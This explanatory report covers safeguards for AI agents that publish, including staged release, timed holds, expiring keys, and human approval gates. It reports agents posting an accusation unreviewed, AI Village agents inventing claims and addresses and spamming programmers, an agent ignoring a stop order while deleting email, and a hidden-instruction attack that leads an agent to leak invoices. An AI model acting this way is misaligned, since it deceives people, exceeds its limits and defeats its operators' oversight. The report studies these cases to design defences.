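The researchers' software did catch more attacks than the simpler rule. In other runs, attackers had hidden instructions in material that the agent read. In 29 of those runs, an attack succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. Their software would have asked about that action in all 29, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. The whole difference came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, and the count fell to 18 when the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading. The precaution is sensible because a web address can carry private text to whoever runs the site, which means that a tool meant only for reading pages can also publish information.

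The replay can't show what would have happened next, because nobody approved or refused anything. Most of the runs were about customer service. A set of 21 attack-free runs in a simulated workplace chat came closest to a publishing agent's work. In those runs, the software would have asked for approval on 47 of 116 calls.

### Scores instead of classes

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives each action a score from 0 to 1. For each tool, a person first writes down which other actions could undo its effects, how certain that is and what would be lost. Before the agent changes anything, the software looks for a series of steps that would undo the change.

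The score for an exact undo is the author's confidence in it. For a partial undo, that confidence is multiplied by the share it would recover, so an undo with 0.95 confidence that loses one tenth scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. A series of steps takes the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software blocks any series that scores below 0.80.

They tested this with six models on airline, retail and telecom customer service. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and industry. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, but most did worse on the retail tasks, perhaps because the software blocked returns and exchanges that customers had asked for.

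In another airline test, the software ran without most of its rules for undoing actions, so it blocked nearly every change. The improvement was about the same as with all the rules in place (0.087 against 0.080), so it may have come simply from stopping the agent more often. The task scores also don't measure how much harm the software prevented.

The scores are of little use for comparing publications because every outbound message gets 0, whether it is a comment in a thread with three readers or a press release. An operator deciding which to check first would want to know how many people each would reach and whether a correction could reach the same people.

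Few systems offer any kind of rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works, most of them about agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 with any form of rollback. The 27 include systems that restore an agent's memory or clean up a half-finished task, so according to the survey, the figure almost certainly overstates how many can undo effects in the outside world. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had gone wrong, or what resources it required. The survey isn't exhaustive, but it included a specific search for work on rollback, so it probably didn't miss a large body of it.

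Restoring an agent's memory can also cause it to repeat the damage. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent restored to an earlier point may make slightly different versions of its old requests, which outside services treat as new. Suppose an agent posts an accusation at noon, and at one o'clock the operator deletes the post and restores the agent from that morning's backup. The agent has no record of the post or its deletion, and may publish the accusation again. The operator should keep a list of what the agent has published outside the backup, and give it to the agent before restarting it.

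## Publishing in stages

Nobody can take a post back from someone who has read it, so the surest way to keep a post retractable is to delay when people first read it. Staged publication releases a post in steps, each reaching more people than the last, with a chance to stop between steps. Other designs let everyone read the post immediately but try to limit how many copies readers keep.

The neighborhood news blog described earlier shows what each design can do. Its agent confused two shops with similar names and wrongly reported that a bakery had failed its hygiene inspection.

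### Drafts

A draft can be withdrawn as long as only the agent and its operator can read it. WordPress.com, a large blog host, has let agents write to its customers' sites since March 2026. According to The Next Web's *WordPress.com lets AI agents write, publish, and manage your site* (2026), an agent must describe each change and ask for confirmation, and its new posts start as drafts. Edits to a published post go live immediately, after a warning. Deleted posts stay in the trash for 30 days, so the owner can restore any that an agent shouldn't have deleted, but deletion doesn't remove copies outside the site.

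The host also enforces user roles, and a Contributor can write drafts but can't publish them. Giving the agent that role is safer than telling it not to publish, because an agent can ignore or lose an instruction.

Holding posts as drafts fails if the agent has another way to publish, or if the drafts are stored somewhere public. MJ Rathbun's blog was in a public GitHub repository, so anyone could have read drafts kept there.

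GitHub's system for running agents doesn't let them post directly. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), an agent can read a project, but its comments and pull requests go into a buffer. Once the agent has finished, other software discards any kind of action the owner hasn't allowed, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted web addresses. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a further scan for leaked passwords and malicious code. None of these checks would catch a factual error, such as a post that names the wrong bakery. Owners can turn on a preview, covered in GitHub's *Staged Mode*, to see what the agent would have posted. With the preview off, the system may publish whatever passes the checks without anyone reading it, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*.

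Some mistakes are visible only across several steps. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a log containing a password, summarizes it, and prepares a message to coworkers. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may leak the password. The paper's software holds everything the agent tries to send in an outbox, records which earlier results each message draws on, and checks the whole task before releasing anything. In tests on 45 tasks that each led to a violation when the agent ran normally, checks modeled on existing defenses stopped 14 violations and the outbox stopped all 45. Each violation broke a rule that software could check, such as a ban on sending a secret to the wrong place. The outbox can't undo a message after releasing it, and it doesn't suit a task in which the agent has to email someone and wait for the answer.

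When several agents work together, one may send out something that another is about to change. *CoAgent* (2026) prevents this by blocking irreversible tool calls, such as sending external email, until every agent ahead in the order has committed its work. On the news blog, this would stop one agent from emailing the bakery story to subscribers while another was still correcting it.

Package registries have begun to offer drafts too. Npm made staged publishing generally available in May 2026. An author's software uploads the finished package to a queue, and users can install it only after a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Owners can restrict an automated account to the queue, so npm rejects its attempts to publish directly, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). Since September, the approval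 button has stayed disabled until a malware scan finishes (GitHub, *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026).

A staged package's contents stay private in the queue, but its name may become public. When someone stages a new package, npm publishes an empty placeholder under its name. If an agent put an insult in the name, the insult would be public before anyone approved it.

Programmers disagreed about how much the queue would help. InfoQ (2026) quotes a security researcher who wanted everyone to turn it on that day, a critic who called it a "band aid", and a third person who pointed out that it helps only "if maintainers actually use it". The third point also applies to agents, because an agent that still has a password for direct publishing can skip the queue.

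### A timed hold

A hold keeps a finished post private for a set time and then releases it unless someone objects. Gmail's 30-second hold is long enough for someone who notices a wrong address just after pressing "Send", but it's of little use to an operator who is asleep. Outlook users can create a rule that keeps every outgoing message in the Outbox for up to 120 minutes, according to Microsoft.

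The wait before arXiv announces a new paper works as a hold too.

A hold can catch a mistake only if something happens during it, such as another person reading the post. Rathbun apologized quickly for the attack on Shambaugh, but only after other developers had objected. If nobody had read the post during a one-day hold, the agent might still have judged the post justified and published it.

### How much a hold can help

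The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose outside copies of a post appear at random, at an average rate of λ an hour, and that each appears independently of the others. The chance that no outside copy exists after the post has been public for *t* hours is then

e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. Suppose λ is 0.5, or one copy every two hours on average, and the operator finds the error six hours after the agent finishes the post. With a hold, the clock for copying starts only when the hold ends.

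| What happens | Hours in public | Chance of no outside copy |
|---|---|---|
| No hold, and the operator finds the error at hour 6 | 6 | e^(−3), about 5% |
| A private hold for the first 4 hours, and the operator finds the error at hour 6 | 2 | e^(−1), about 37% |
| A private hold for 6 hours, and the operator finds the error just before it ends | 0 | 100% |
| A private hold for 4 hours, but only a public reader can spot the error, 6 hours after release | 6 | e^(−3), about 5% |

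In the second row, the operator might come home at hour 6 and compare the post with the inspection record, whether or not the post is public. In the last row, the inspector's record is wrong, and only a customer who was in the bakery that day knows it. The hold has no benefit in that case because it delays the discovery by as long as it delays the copying. If an agent's errors were split evenly between these two kinds, a four-hour hold would leave the operator with no outside copies about 21% of the time.

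Real copying also comes in bursts. Feed readers fetch a new post within an hour or so, subscribers open their emails, and someone posts the link in a forum. Suppose a post averages 2.5 copies in the first hour and 0.1 in each hour after that. The average over six hours is still 3 copies, and the chance that there are none is still about 5%. But with a four-hour hold, the post would be public for two hours and average 2.6 copies, so the chance of no copies would be only about 7% instead of 37%. An operator who expects a burst gains little from a hold that ends before someone has found the error.

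An average taken over many posts can also mislead. Suppose half the posts are never copied and the other half are copied once an hour on average. The overall average is 0.5 copies an hour, and about half of all posts are still uncopied after six hours, but almost all of those are posts that nobody cared about. A post in the other half has about a 0.25% chance of staying uncopied that long, and an accusation against a well-known local bakery would probably be in that half.

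### A small first audience

Some errors are caught only when people read the post, and the operator can choose who reads it first. The agent might put the bakery post on a password-protected page and send it to ten volunteers who know the neighborhood. One of them may know that two shops have similar names. The bakery's owner would be an even better reader, and journalists routinely ask the subject of an accusation to respond before they publish it.

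Releasing a post to a limited group is already publication, because the operator can't stop readers from taking a screenshot or forwarding the text. But the operator knows who they are and can write to all of them if the post turns out to be wrong.

Suppose that in the model this small group makes copies at a tenth of the public rate, or 0.05 an hour. If one of them spots the error after four hours, the chance that no outside copy exists is about 82%. If they all miss it and the operator finds it after two further hours in public, the chance is about 30%, compared with 37% after a fully private hold. Showing the post to the group first slightly raises the risk of outside copies but gives the operator a better chance of finding the error.

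An unlisted address restricts access much less than a password does. Anyone who has the address can pass it on, and if someone posts it publicly, crawlers can follow it.

### Requests to crawlers and caches

A site can also make a post public and use robots.txt to ask crawlers not to fetch it, or a "noindex" tag to ask search engines not to list it. Using both can keep the tag from working, because a crawler that obeys robots.txt never reads the tag. The page's address can then still appear in search results if other sites link to it.

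The operator can avoid this by setting different rules for different crawlers. Robots.txt could disallow Common Crawl's crawler, which might put the post in training sets, but allow Google's crawler to read the "noindex" tag. The rule should cover a whole folder of new posts, because robots.txt is public and listing a single post would reveal its address.

These requests work only if crawlers comply, and they don't apply to people. A reader can still save the post in the Wayback Machine or copy it into a forum. Adding a request also doesn't affect copies that a crawler has already collected.

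Short cache lifetimes have smaller drawbacks and are usually worth having. The site might let caches keep a new post for only 60 seconds during its first week, when the operator is most likely to find errors, and for up to a day at a time after that. It could also use "no-store", which tells caches not to keep the post at all. The server has to answer more requests, which hardly matters for a small blog. Browsers will still show the old text in a tab that is already open, and archives keep their copies regardless of the lifetime. GitHub Pages doesn't let site owners change its ten-minute lifetime, so an agent that needs a shorter one needs another host.

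### Publishing a link in place of the text

Suppose the agent announces the bakery post in a forum, on Mastodon and in an email to 200 subscribers. If it pastes in the full text, the operator can't edit most of the copies. If it posts only a link to a page on the operator's server, the operator can replace that one page, and everyone who clicks afterwards will see the new version.

Publishing in stages works only if the announcement is harmless on its own. "Maple Street bakery fails hygiene inspection" contains the whole accusation, and people who never click the link will remember it. Many forums, chat programs and Mastodon servers also fetch and store the linked page's title, a summary and a picture to show a preview. The publishing tool should therefore give the page a neutral title and summary, such as "This month's hygiene inspections".

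Readers have some reason to dislike the arrangement. Someone who recommends the post on Monday may find on Friday that their recommendation leads to a different text. And if the operator stops paying for the site, any retraction disappears along with the post, but people may still remember the post or have screenshots of it.

### Messages that expire

In *Vanish* (2009), Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues tried to make every copy of a message unreadable at the same time, including copies the sender didn't know about. The key needed to read the message disappears, while the message itself stays where it is.

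Vanish stored the key in a distributed hash table, a network of ordinary people's computers that together store small pieces of data under numbered addresses. It used the one belonging to Vuze, a file-sharing program, which had about a million computers and discarded stored data after eight hours. It worked like this:

1. The sender's computer encrypts the message with a random key that even the sender never sees.

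2. It splits the key into shares, ten by default, any seven of which are enough to rebuild it. To do this, it picks a random polynomial of degree six whose value at zero is the key, and uses ten other points on the curve as the shares. Seven points determine the curve completely, while six are consistent with every possible key.

3. It generates a second random number, calculates ten addresses in the network from it, stores one share at each, and deletes its own copy of the key.

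4. The sender emails or posts the encrypted message together with the second number.

5. The reader's computer calculates the same addresses, collects at least seven shares, rebuilds the key and displays the message.

6. After about eight hours the network drops the shares. From then on the encrypted message is useless to everyone, including the sender and the intended reader.

Splitting the key also made the timing more dependable. When the researchers stored a key in one piece, about 1% of messages became unreadable too early and about 5% stayed readable long after the eight hours. When they split it into 50 shares and a reader needed 45, each problem affected less than 0.1% of messages. When a reader needed 99 of 100 shares, messages lasted only about four hours, because computers were always leaving the network.

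Vanish protected against someone who obtained an old message after it had expired, such as a lawyer with a subpoena. Geambasu and colleagues assumed that this person hadn't known in advance which message to go after, and that the intended readers could be trusted. They acknowledged that a reader could print the message before it expired.

### How the attack on Vanish worked

An attacker who saved everything in the network before it expired wouldn't need to know in advance which messages mattered. Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues showed in *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs* (2010) that such an attack was cheap.

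The attackers used a Sybil attack, in which one party joins a network under many false identities. Vuze copied each piece of data to as many as 20 computers so that it would survive when some of them switched off. It sent copies to newcomers as soon as they joined and refreshed the others about every 30 minutes. A false identity therefore needed only about three minutes in one position in the network to collect nearly everything stored nearby, so it could cover 160 positions in eight hours.

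Their first version added 268 lines to Vuze's program and ran on ten small rented computers. It collected 957 of 1,040 test shares, or 92%, and opened all 104 test messages. Missing 8% of the shares hardly mattered, because an attacker with a 92% chance of getting each share has about a 99.4% chance of getting at least the seven out of ten needed to open a message.

A more efficient version of the attack could open 99% of messages at the default setting for about $5,900 a year. Geambasu and colleagues had estimated that opening a quarter of messages with such an attack, at the stronger setting of 45 shares out of 50, would cost at least $860,000 a year. Wolchok and colleagues put the cost of that task below $5,000. The earlier estimate had assumed that the false identities must run continuously, using Vuze's own program, which needed a lot of memory.

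The stronger setting gave less protection than it seemed to. An attacker with 86% of the shares could open a quarter of the messages, and one with 93% could open nine tenths. Storing a year's worth of possible shares would cost less than $80.

Wolchok and colleagues noted that Vuze made many copies of data because its users wanted it to survive, while Vanish needed few copies and reliable deletion. The same conflict can arise for any publisher who relies on someone else's system to delete posts. They also worried that people who expected their messages to disappear would be less careful about what they wrote. An operator who trusts that an agent's posts will expire might likewise stop checking them.

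The Vanish team accepted that the network had been too easy to harvest. According to the University of Washington, they worked with Vuze to limit copying and false identities, and released a version that split keys between two networks. The improvement was two orders of magnitude, according to the university's slides. Wolchok and colleagues doubted that a public network could ever give strong protection, since anyone can join it and read what it stores.

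Most later designs again relied on a trusted party. *X-pire!* (2011), which made photos on social networks expire, kept the keys on a central server. *Self-Expiring Data Capsule using Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) relied on a protected part of a computer's processor. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a key service that erases each key on a schedule. The service can't easily get the time from a trusted source, so it keeps a record of the latest time it has received, which never moves backward. If someone sets the clock far ahead, data expires early.

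For an agent's blog, a central server has one advantage over Vanish, because the operator can delete a key on the day someone finds an error instead of waiting for a date chosen in advance. But any visitor to a public post must be able to get its key, so a crawler that loads the page as a browser would can get it too. Deleting the key only cuts off people who saved the encrypted version and never opened it. *EphPub* (2010), another expiring design from the same period, also can't stop readers who saved the text or the key before it expired. A link to an ordinary page on the operator's server gives much the same protection and is far simpler.

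### What a reader can keep

No design can let people read a text and also stop them from keeping a copy. The messaging app Signal has a timer that deletes messages after they have been read, which it describes as a way for friends to keep their history tidy. The timer isn't meant for use against an adversary, who can photograph the screen with another camera. A device has to turn data into sights and sounds for people to perceive it, and people can record those. The ACLU of Florida calls this the "analog hole".

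Copies can also survive without anyone meaning to keep them. According to EFF, a digital rights group, Signal still shows about 70 characters of a deleted message if someone quoted it in a reply. That is enough for a claim such as "the Maple Street bakery failed its hygiene inspection". EFF also says a reader's backup may include deleted messages that were visible when the backup ran.

### A publishing tool for an agent with a blog

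Waghmare and Sufi conclude that an agent shouldn't be allowed to act alone just because an undo command exists. They also want someone to have verified that the recovery works, which for a publishing tool means rehearsing withdrawals. The version below is for the neighborhood news blog, and its suggested times are untested.

1. **Draft.** The agent writes to a private folder. It has no password for the blog, the mailing list or the forum accounts. A separate program holds those passwords and accepts only drafts that have gone through the remaining steps.

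2. **Automatic checks.** The program looks for passwords, private addresses and phone numbers. It compares every business name and street address with the source the agent cites, which would have caught the bakery mistake. It flags posts that criticize a named person or business, and refuses more than a set number of posts a day.

3. **Hold.** A notice about a street fair might wait an hour, and a flagged post a full day. The operator gets the draft when the hold begins. A fresh session of the agent, without the first session's notes, checks each claim against its source. Any change to the text restarts the clock, because otherwise the agent could slip in a new paragraph during the last minute. Who has to approve a flagged post is a separate decision.

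4. **Limited release.** The program puts the post behind a password, sends the address to the volunteers and to any business the post criticizes, and records who received it. The post stays out of the feed, and caches may not store it.

5. **Full release.** The program removes the password, adds the post to the feed, and sends announcements with a neutral title and a link. It lets caches keep the page for 60 seconds at first. It also saves a list of every address, email, comment and feed entry it has created, in a place the agent can't edit.

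6. **Withdrawal.** The operator presses one button, and the program works through the list:

   - It pauses the agent and cancels any announcements that are still waiting.
   - It replaces the post with a tombstone at the same address. The tombstone gives the date, who withdrew the post, the reason, and the correct information. For the bakery, it would say that the failed inspection was at a different shop. If the post had revealed someone's home address, the tombstone would leave the address out.
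   - It purges the delivery network's copies of the post, the home page, the feed and any pictures. This has to come after the replacement, or the network could fetch the old text again a second later.
   - It notifies the people it can reach, by updating the feed entry under its old identifier, emailing everyone who got the announcement, replying in the forum thread and editing the Mastodon post.
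   - It prepares removal requests for search engines, archives and sites that quoted the post, which the operator reviews and sends.
   - A day, a week and a month later, it searches the web for a distinctive sentence from the post and reports any copies it finds.

If the post exposed private information, the server should send the tombstone with a 410 error, so that search engines drop the page. If the post made a false accusation that people may already have heard, the tombstone should be an ordinary page, so that the correction stays in search results.

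The operator should run the whole routine on a harmless post before giving the agent any real work. An expired password, or a mailing list that rejects a second message on the same day, is much easier to fix then.

### Urgent warnings, search and citation

If one post in fifty contains an error that a hold would catch, the hold delays 49 accurate posts to stop one. For most neighborhood news, the delay does little harm. But if the water company announces at 8:00 a.m. that tap water is unsafe, a four-hour hold would delay the warning until noon, and people could drink the water all morning.

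The tool could release such posts immediately if they only repeat a notice from an official source and link to it. The program should decide this from a list of sources, because an agent that can label its own posts urgent can skip the hold at any time. The program should still check that the link works and that the street names match. A false warning can lead people to buy bottled water within minutes, so the operator must be ready to correct it just as quickly. Software updates raise a similar problem. A security fix may sit in npm's queue while the only maintainer sleeps, leaving users exposed until morning.

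One reason to use "noindex" sparingly is that search engines can be slow to revisit a small blog after the operator removes the tag. Hiding a post for its first day could therefore keep it out of search results for much longer, and people looking for the inspection results would meanwhile find somebody else's account, which may be worse. A password during the limited release keeps crawlers out without this delay, provided that nothing links to the page until the password is removed.

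People who cite a post need later readers to be able to find the words they cited. A link can't assure them of that if the operator can rewrite or delete the page, and a post that expires is even worse for them. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) argues that publishing software should offer to archive a page whenever its owner meaningfully updates it, which is nearly the opposite of a "no archive" request. The essay grew out of a project that had saved many pages dozens of times, some more than fifty, because nothing saved them at the right moment.

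An operator can reconcile the two by delaying the archiving. The tool could submit each post to an archive perhaps a week after full release, when most error reports from readers have come in. Until then, the page could carry a note that the text may still change, so that anyone citing it before then knows to save a copy.

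## Human approval before publication

The publishing tool for the neighborhood news blog flags any post that criticizes a named person or business, and somebody has to decide whether to release it. Unlike a timed hold, an approval gate never releases a post just because nobody objected.

Requiring human approval might have stopped MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh, which the operator says they never read before it was published. But people who get a lot of approval requests often stop reading them, and even careful reviewers miss errors they could catch only by looking something up. Approval requests therefore have to include the information reviewers need and be rare enough that reviewers read them.

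### What a gate needs

Suppose the agent has confused the two shops again and asks to publish its post about the bakery. The approver should see something like this:

| Item | For the bakery post |
|---|---|
| Text | The whole post as readers would see it, including the headline, pictures and link preview |
| Destination | The blog, its feed and one forum thread |
| Audience | The public, plus 200 email subscribers |
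| People and businesses named | The Maple Street bakery, whose owner nobody has contacted |
| Evidence | The inspection record, with its shop name and address next to the ones in the post |
| Original instruction | "Report this month's hygiene inspections," in the operator's own words |

The program should take these details from the draft and the planned commands. If the agent writes the summary, it might call the post "an update on local inspections", which is true but leaves out the accusation.

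An approver may need to see the history of a request as well as the request itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a document lead it to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the approver has no reason to refuse unless the approval gate also shows where the file's contents came from.

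An approval should apply only to what the operator saw. When the operator approves a post, the program can compute a hash of the text, pictures, destination and audience, and store it with the approval. It computes the hash again just before publishing. If the agent has changed a word or added a mailing list, the two hashes differ and the post goes back to the operator. The approval should also expire after a day or so, because the facts can change. For example, a bakery that failed an inspection might pass a second one before the post is published.

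If nobody answers the approval request, the post stays a draft. The agent must also be unable to approve its own posts. An agent that controls the operator's browser can click "Approve" as easily as the operator can, so the approval should come from a device or account that the agent can't use. Staged publishing on npm does this by asking the maintainer for a second proof of identity.

An approval system also needs to keep agents from working around a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can find another way. An agent that is refused permission to post to a blog might open an account on another site and post there. The operator can prevent this by letting the agent connect only to listed sites, though that rules out tasks that need the open web.

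### Instructions in a prompt

An operator could instead write "ask me before you post" in the agent's instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and kept going when she told it to stop.

A model told to wait for approval before posting may give more weight to finishing the task, or the software may drop the instruction when it shortens a long conversation. An approval gate runs outside the model, so it holds the post until a person approves it, whether or not the model follows its instructions.

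### The AI Village emails

AI Village gives agents from several companies their own computers, email accounts and an open-ended goal, and lets the public watch. In two weeks in the fall of 2025, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, according to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* Most of the emails contained factual errors or made-up claims. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

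Some of the emails promoted a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits. One charity, Heifer International, replied and turned the tool down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it, and the claim became more exaggerated with each email. Claude Opus 4.1 had a note of the rejection in its memory but eventually wrote that the tool was "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". Other emails promoted a puzzle game with invented testimonials from teachers.

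On December 25 the goal was "Do random acts of kindness", and the agents began thanking well-known programmers. Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go language, responded with a furious public post. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) used the project's logs to work out how Claude Opus 4.5 had emailed him. The agent got Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a GitHub commit, which reveals the author's email. It entered the address, subject and text in separate sessions, and sent the email about six minutes after reporting that it had found him. Nobody had to approve the email before it was sent. The agent then checked that the number of messages in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59.

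It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* quotes AI Village's own summary, which reports hundreds of emails. After complaints from two other programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, the agents switched to building a prototype that people could opt into.

Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, replied to Willison that the team had changed the prompt to tell the agents not to send unsolicited email, and probably should have done so during the earlier campaign. Willison first thought it would be better to disable the agents' email accounts. He then realized that the agents could use a browser to sign up for free webmail, so they needed the instruction as well.

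Human approval would easily have caught some of these errors. An approver who saw the source of each address would have noticed that most had none. The claim about Heifer would have been harder to catch, because a charity might well adopt a free tool. The approver would probably have believed it unless they saw Heifer's rejection next to the draft.

Pike was angry at receiving the email at all, though it contained no obvious falsehood. Willison argues that only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time, and an approval step would at least have required someone to make that decision. That person might still have approved the email, since Binksmith wrote that people reacted more negatively than the team had expected. But the approver could have stopped further emails after the first complaint, unless they had hundreds of requests to review on Christmas Day and were approving them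 without reading closely.

### How closely people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives some idea of how much supervision agents get. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public API and had Claude judge from context how risky each call was and whether a person was involved. Claude estimated that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

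Anthropic also examined sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve its actions. People who had used it fewer than 50 times turned on automatic approval for everything in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it around 750 times did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

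Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, and it advises against rules that require approval for every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The conclusion seems reasonable for code, because a programmer can usually interrupt the agent before the software is released, but interrupting an agent after it has emailed a stranger is too late to help the stranger.

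The study doesn't report publishing separately, so these figures are little help in judging how often agents publish. If Claude judged that a blog post was reversible because someone could delete it, the post isn't in the 0.8%. The study also counts calls, and an agent may make 500 calls to research and write one post. Publishing would be 0.2% of its calls, even if it posted an accusation every day.

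The 73% is an average over all calls, so a person could be involved in 73% of calls but in none of the irreversible ones. It is also an upper bound, because Anthropic checked Claude's judgments and found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Being "in the loop" can also mean giving the agent directions rather than reading a post before it goes out.

### Approval fatigue

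*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that people's scrutiny declines. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on GitHub, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last tenth. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period.

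Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But they didn't measure the code's quality, and if the agents improved, their code would deserve more approvals and need fewer comments.

Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they clicked through familiar approval prompts and skipped review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Some users accept that risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session.

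In 31 of the reports, including some of those 80, a prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever is in the script. Similarly, a prompt showing only "git push" would not have revealed the attack on Shambaugh to Rathbun's operator.

### What reviewers catch

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the information on the screen matters. They had 80 unpaid volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four screens.

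| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, linked to a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

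Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Linking the facts added a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval included zero, so this gain could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the bad requests. Half the requests in the experiment were bad, and an operator who sees one bad draft a month may well be less alert.

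In Yan's experiment, participants without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including a public post saying that the user was traveling. Of the 34 people asked to approve or reject each action individually, seven (21%) allowed the post. Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. Most chose "ask", and 15 of the 31 people who saw the request to post (48%) allowed it.

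The groups weren't fully comparable, because some people joined the second one later without random assignment. But choosing "ask" clearly left much undecided. An operator who never wants an agent to post about someone's whereabouts should choose "never" before there is a particular post to make an exception for.

Reviewers catch some kinds of error much more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, with errors planted among them. People caught 82% of the mistyped figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required applying the rules for which figures count. An approver would probably notice a misspelling in the bakery post, but would be less likely to notice that it names the wrong shop unless the gate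 shows them the inspection record.

Offering money to the most accurate participants made no consistent difference. However, the half who had to enter the right value whenever they marked one as wrong marked fewer values as wrong than the other half. Reviewers should therefore be able to refuse a post with one click, without having to fix it.

Making approval take more work can also help. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students received eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal they had written. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that cited an invented or misapplied theory with made-up references. Students accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions when they didn't have to explain their decisions, and 41% when they had to write a reason for each one. They accepted the good suggestions about as often either way.

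Many of the reasons people gave were superficial, so requiring them may have worked partly by slowing people down. An approval step could require the operator to write a one-sentence reason before releasing a flagged post, such as "I compared the address with the inspection record", but require no reason for rejecting one. Nobody seems to have tested this version.

Human review can work very well. *For the record*, a survey of research on software that writes medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians averaged 4.5 minutes editing each draft, many times longer than Hossain and colleagues' volunteers spent on a request. Clinicians may also remember what the patient said, while the blog's operator wasn't at the inspection. According to the survey, omissions may be particularly hard to spot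 because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

### Rubber stamps and blame

Critics can object that approval gates make things worse when reviewers have too little time and information. If an employee approves 200 posts a day, the approvals are almost no evidence that the posts are true, but each one has the employee's name on it. When a post turns out to be false, the company that chose the agent and the workload can blame the employee, who had half a minute for the review and no inspection record. Readers may also assume that someone checked the post.

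I think the objection is right about gates that require approval too often. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise warns that approving every decision turns into rubber-stamping as the volume grows, and recommends keeping individual approval for high-stakes decisions and monitoring the rest. To be fair to approvers, the program should also record what the gate showed them and how many other requests they had that day. The operator should remain responsible for the post no matter who approved it.

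Several changes can keep the number of requests down or make each one easier to judge.

**The need for approval should depend on the possible harm.** *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that always blocks some actions, always allows others, and sends the rest to a person for approval. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone. Nearly all publications are hard to undo, so a blog's gate has to sort mainly by possible damage. In the replay study described earlier, sorting by recoverability alone eliminated no interruptions. A notice about a street fair could go out without approval, while an accusation or an email to a stranger would need it. As with urgent posts, the program should do the sorting.

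The operator can also read a random sample of the unflagged posts before release. If the sample is one in ten, a single false post still has a 90% chance of going out unread. But if an agent repeats a false claim in 20 emails, as the AI Village agents did with Heifer, the chance that the operator reads at least one of them is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Several copies will probably have gone out by then, so sampling is better for finding an agent's repeated errors than for stopping a particular post.

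**A second model can check each post before the human approver reads it.** Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, which people also find hard to catch. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which matter a great deal in an approval step because each one takes up some of the approver's attention.

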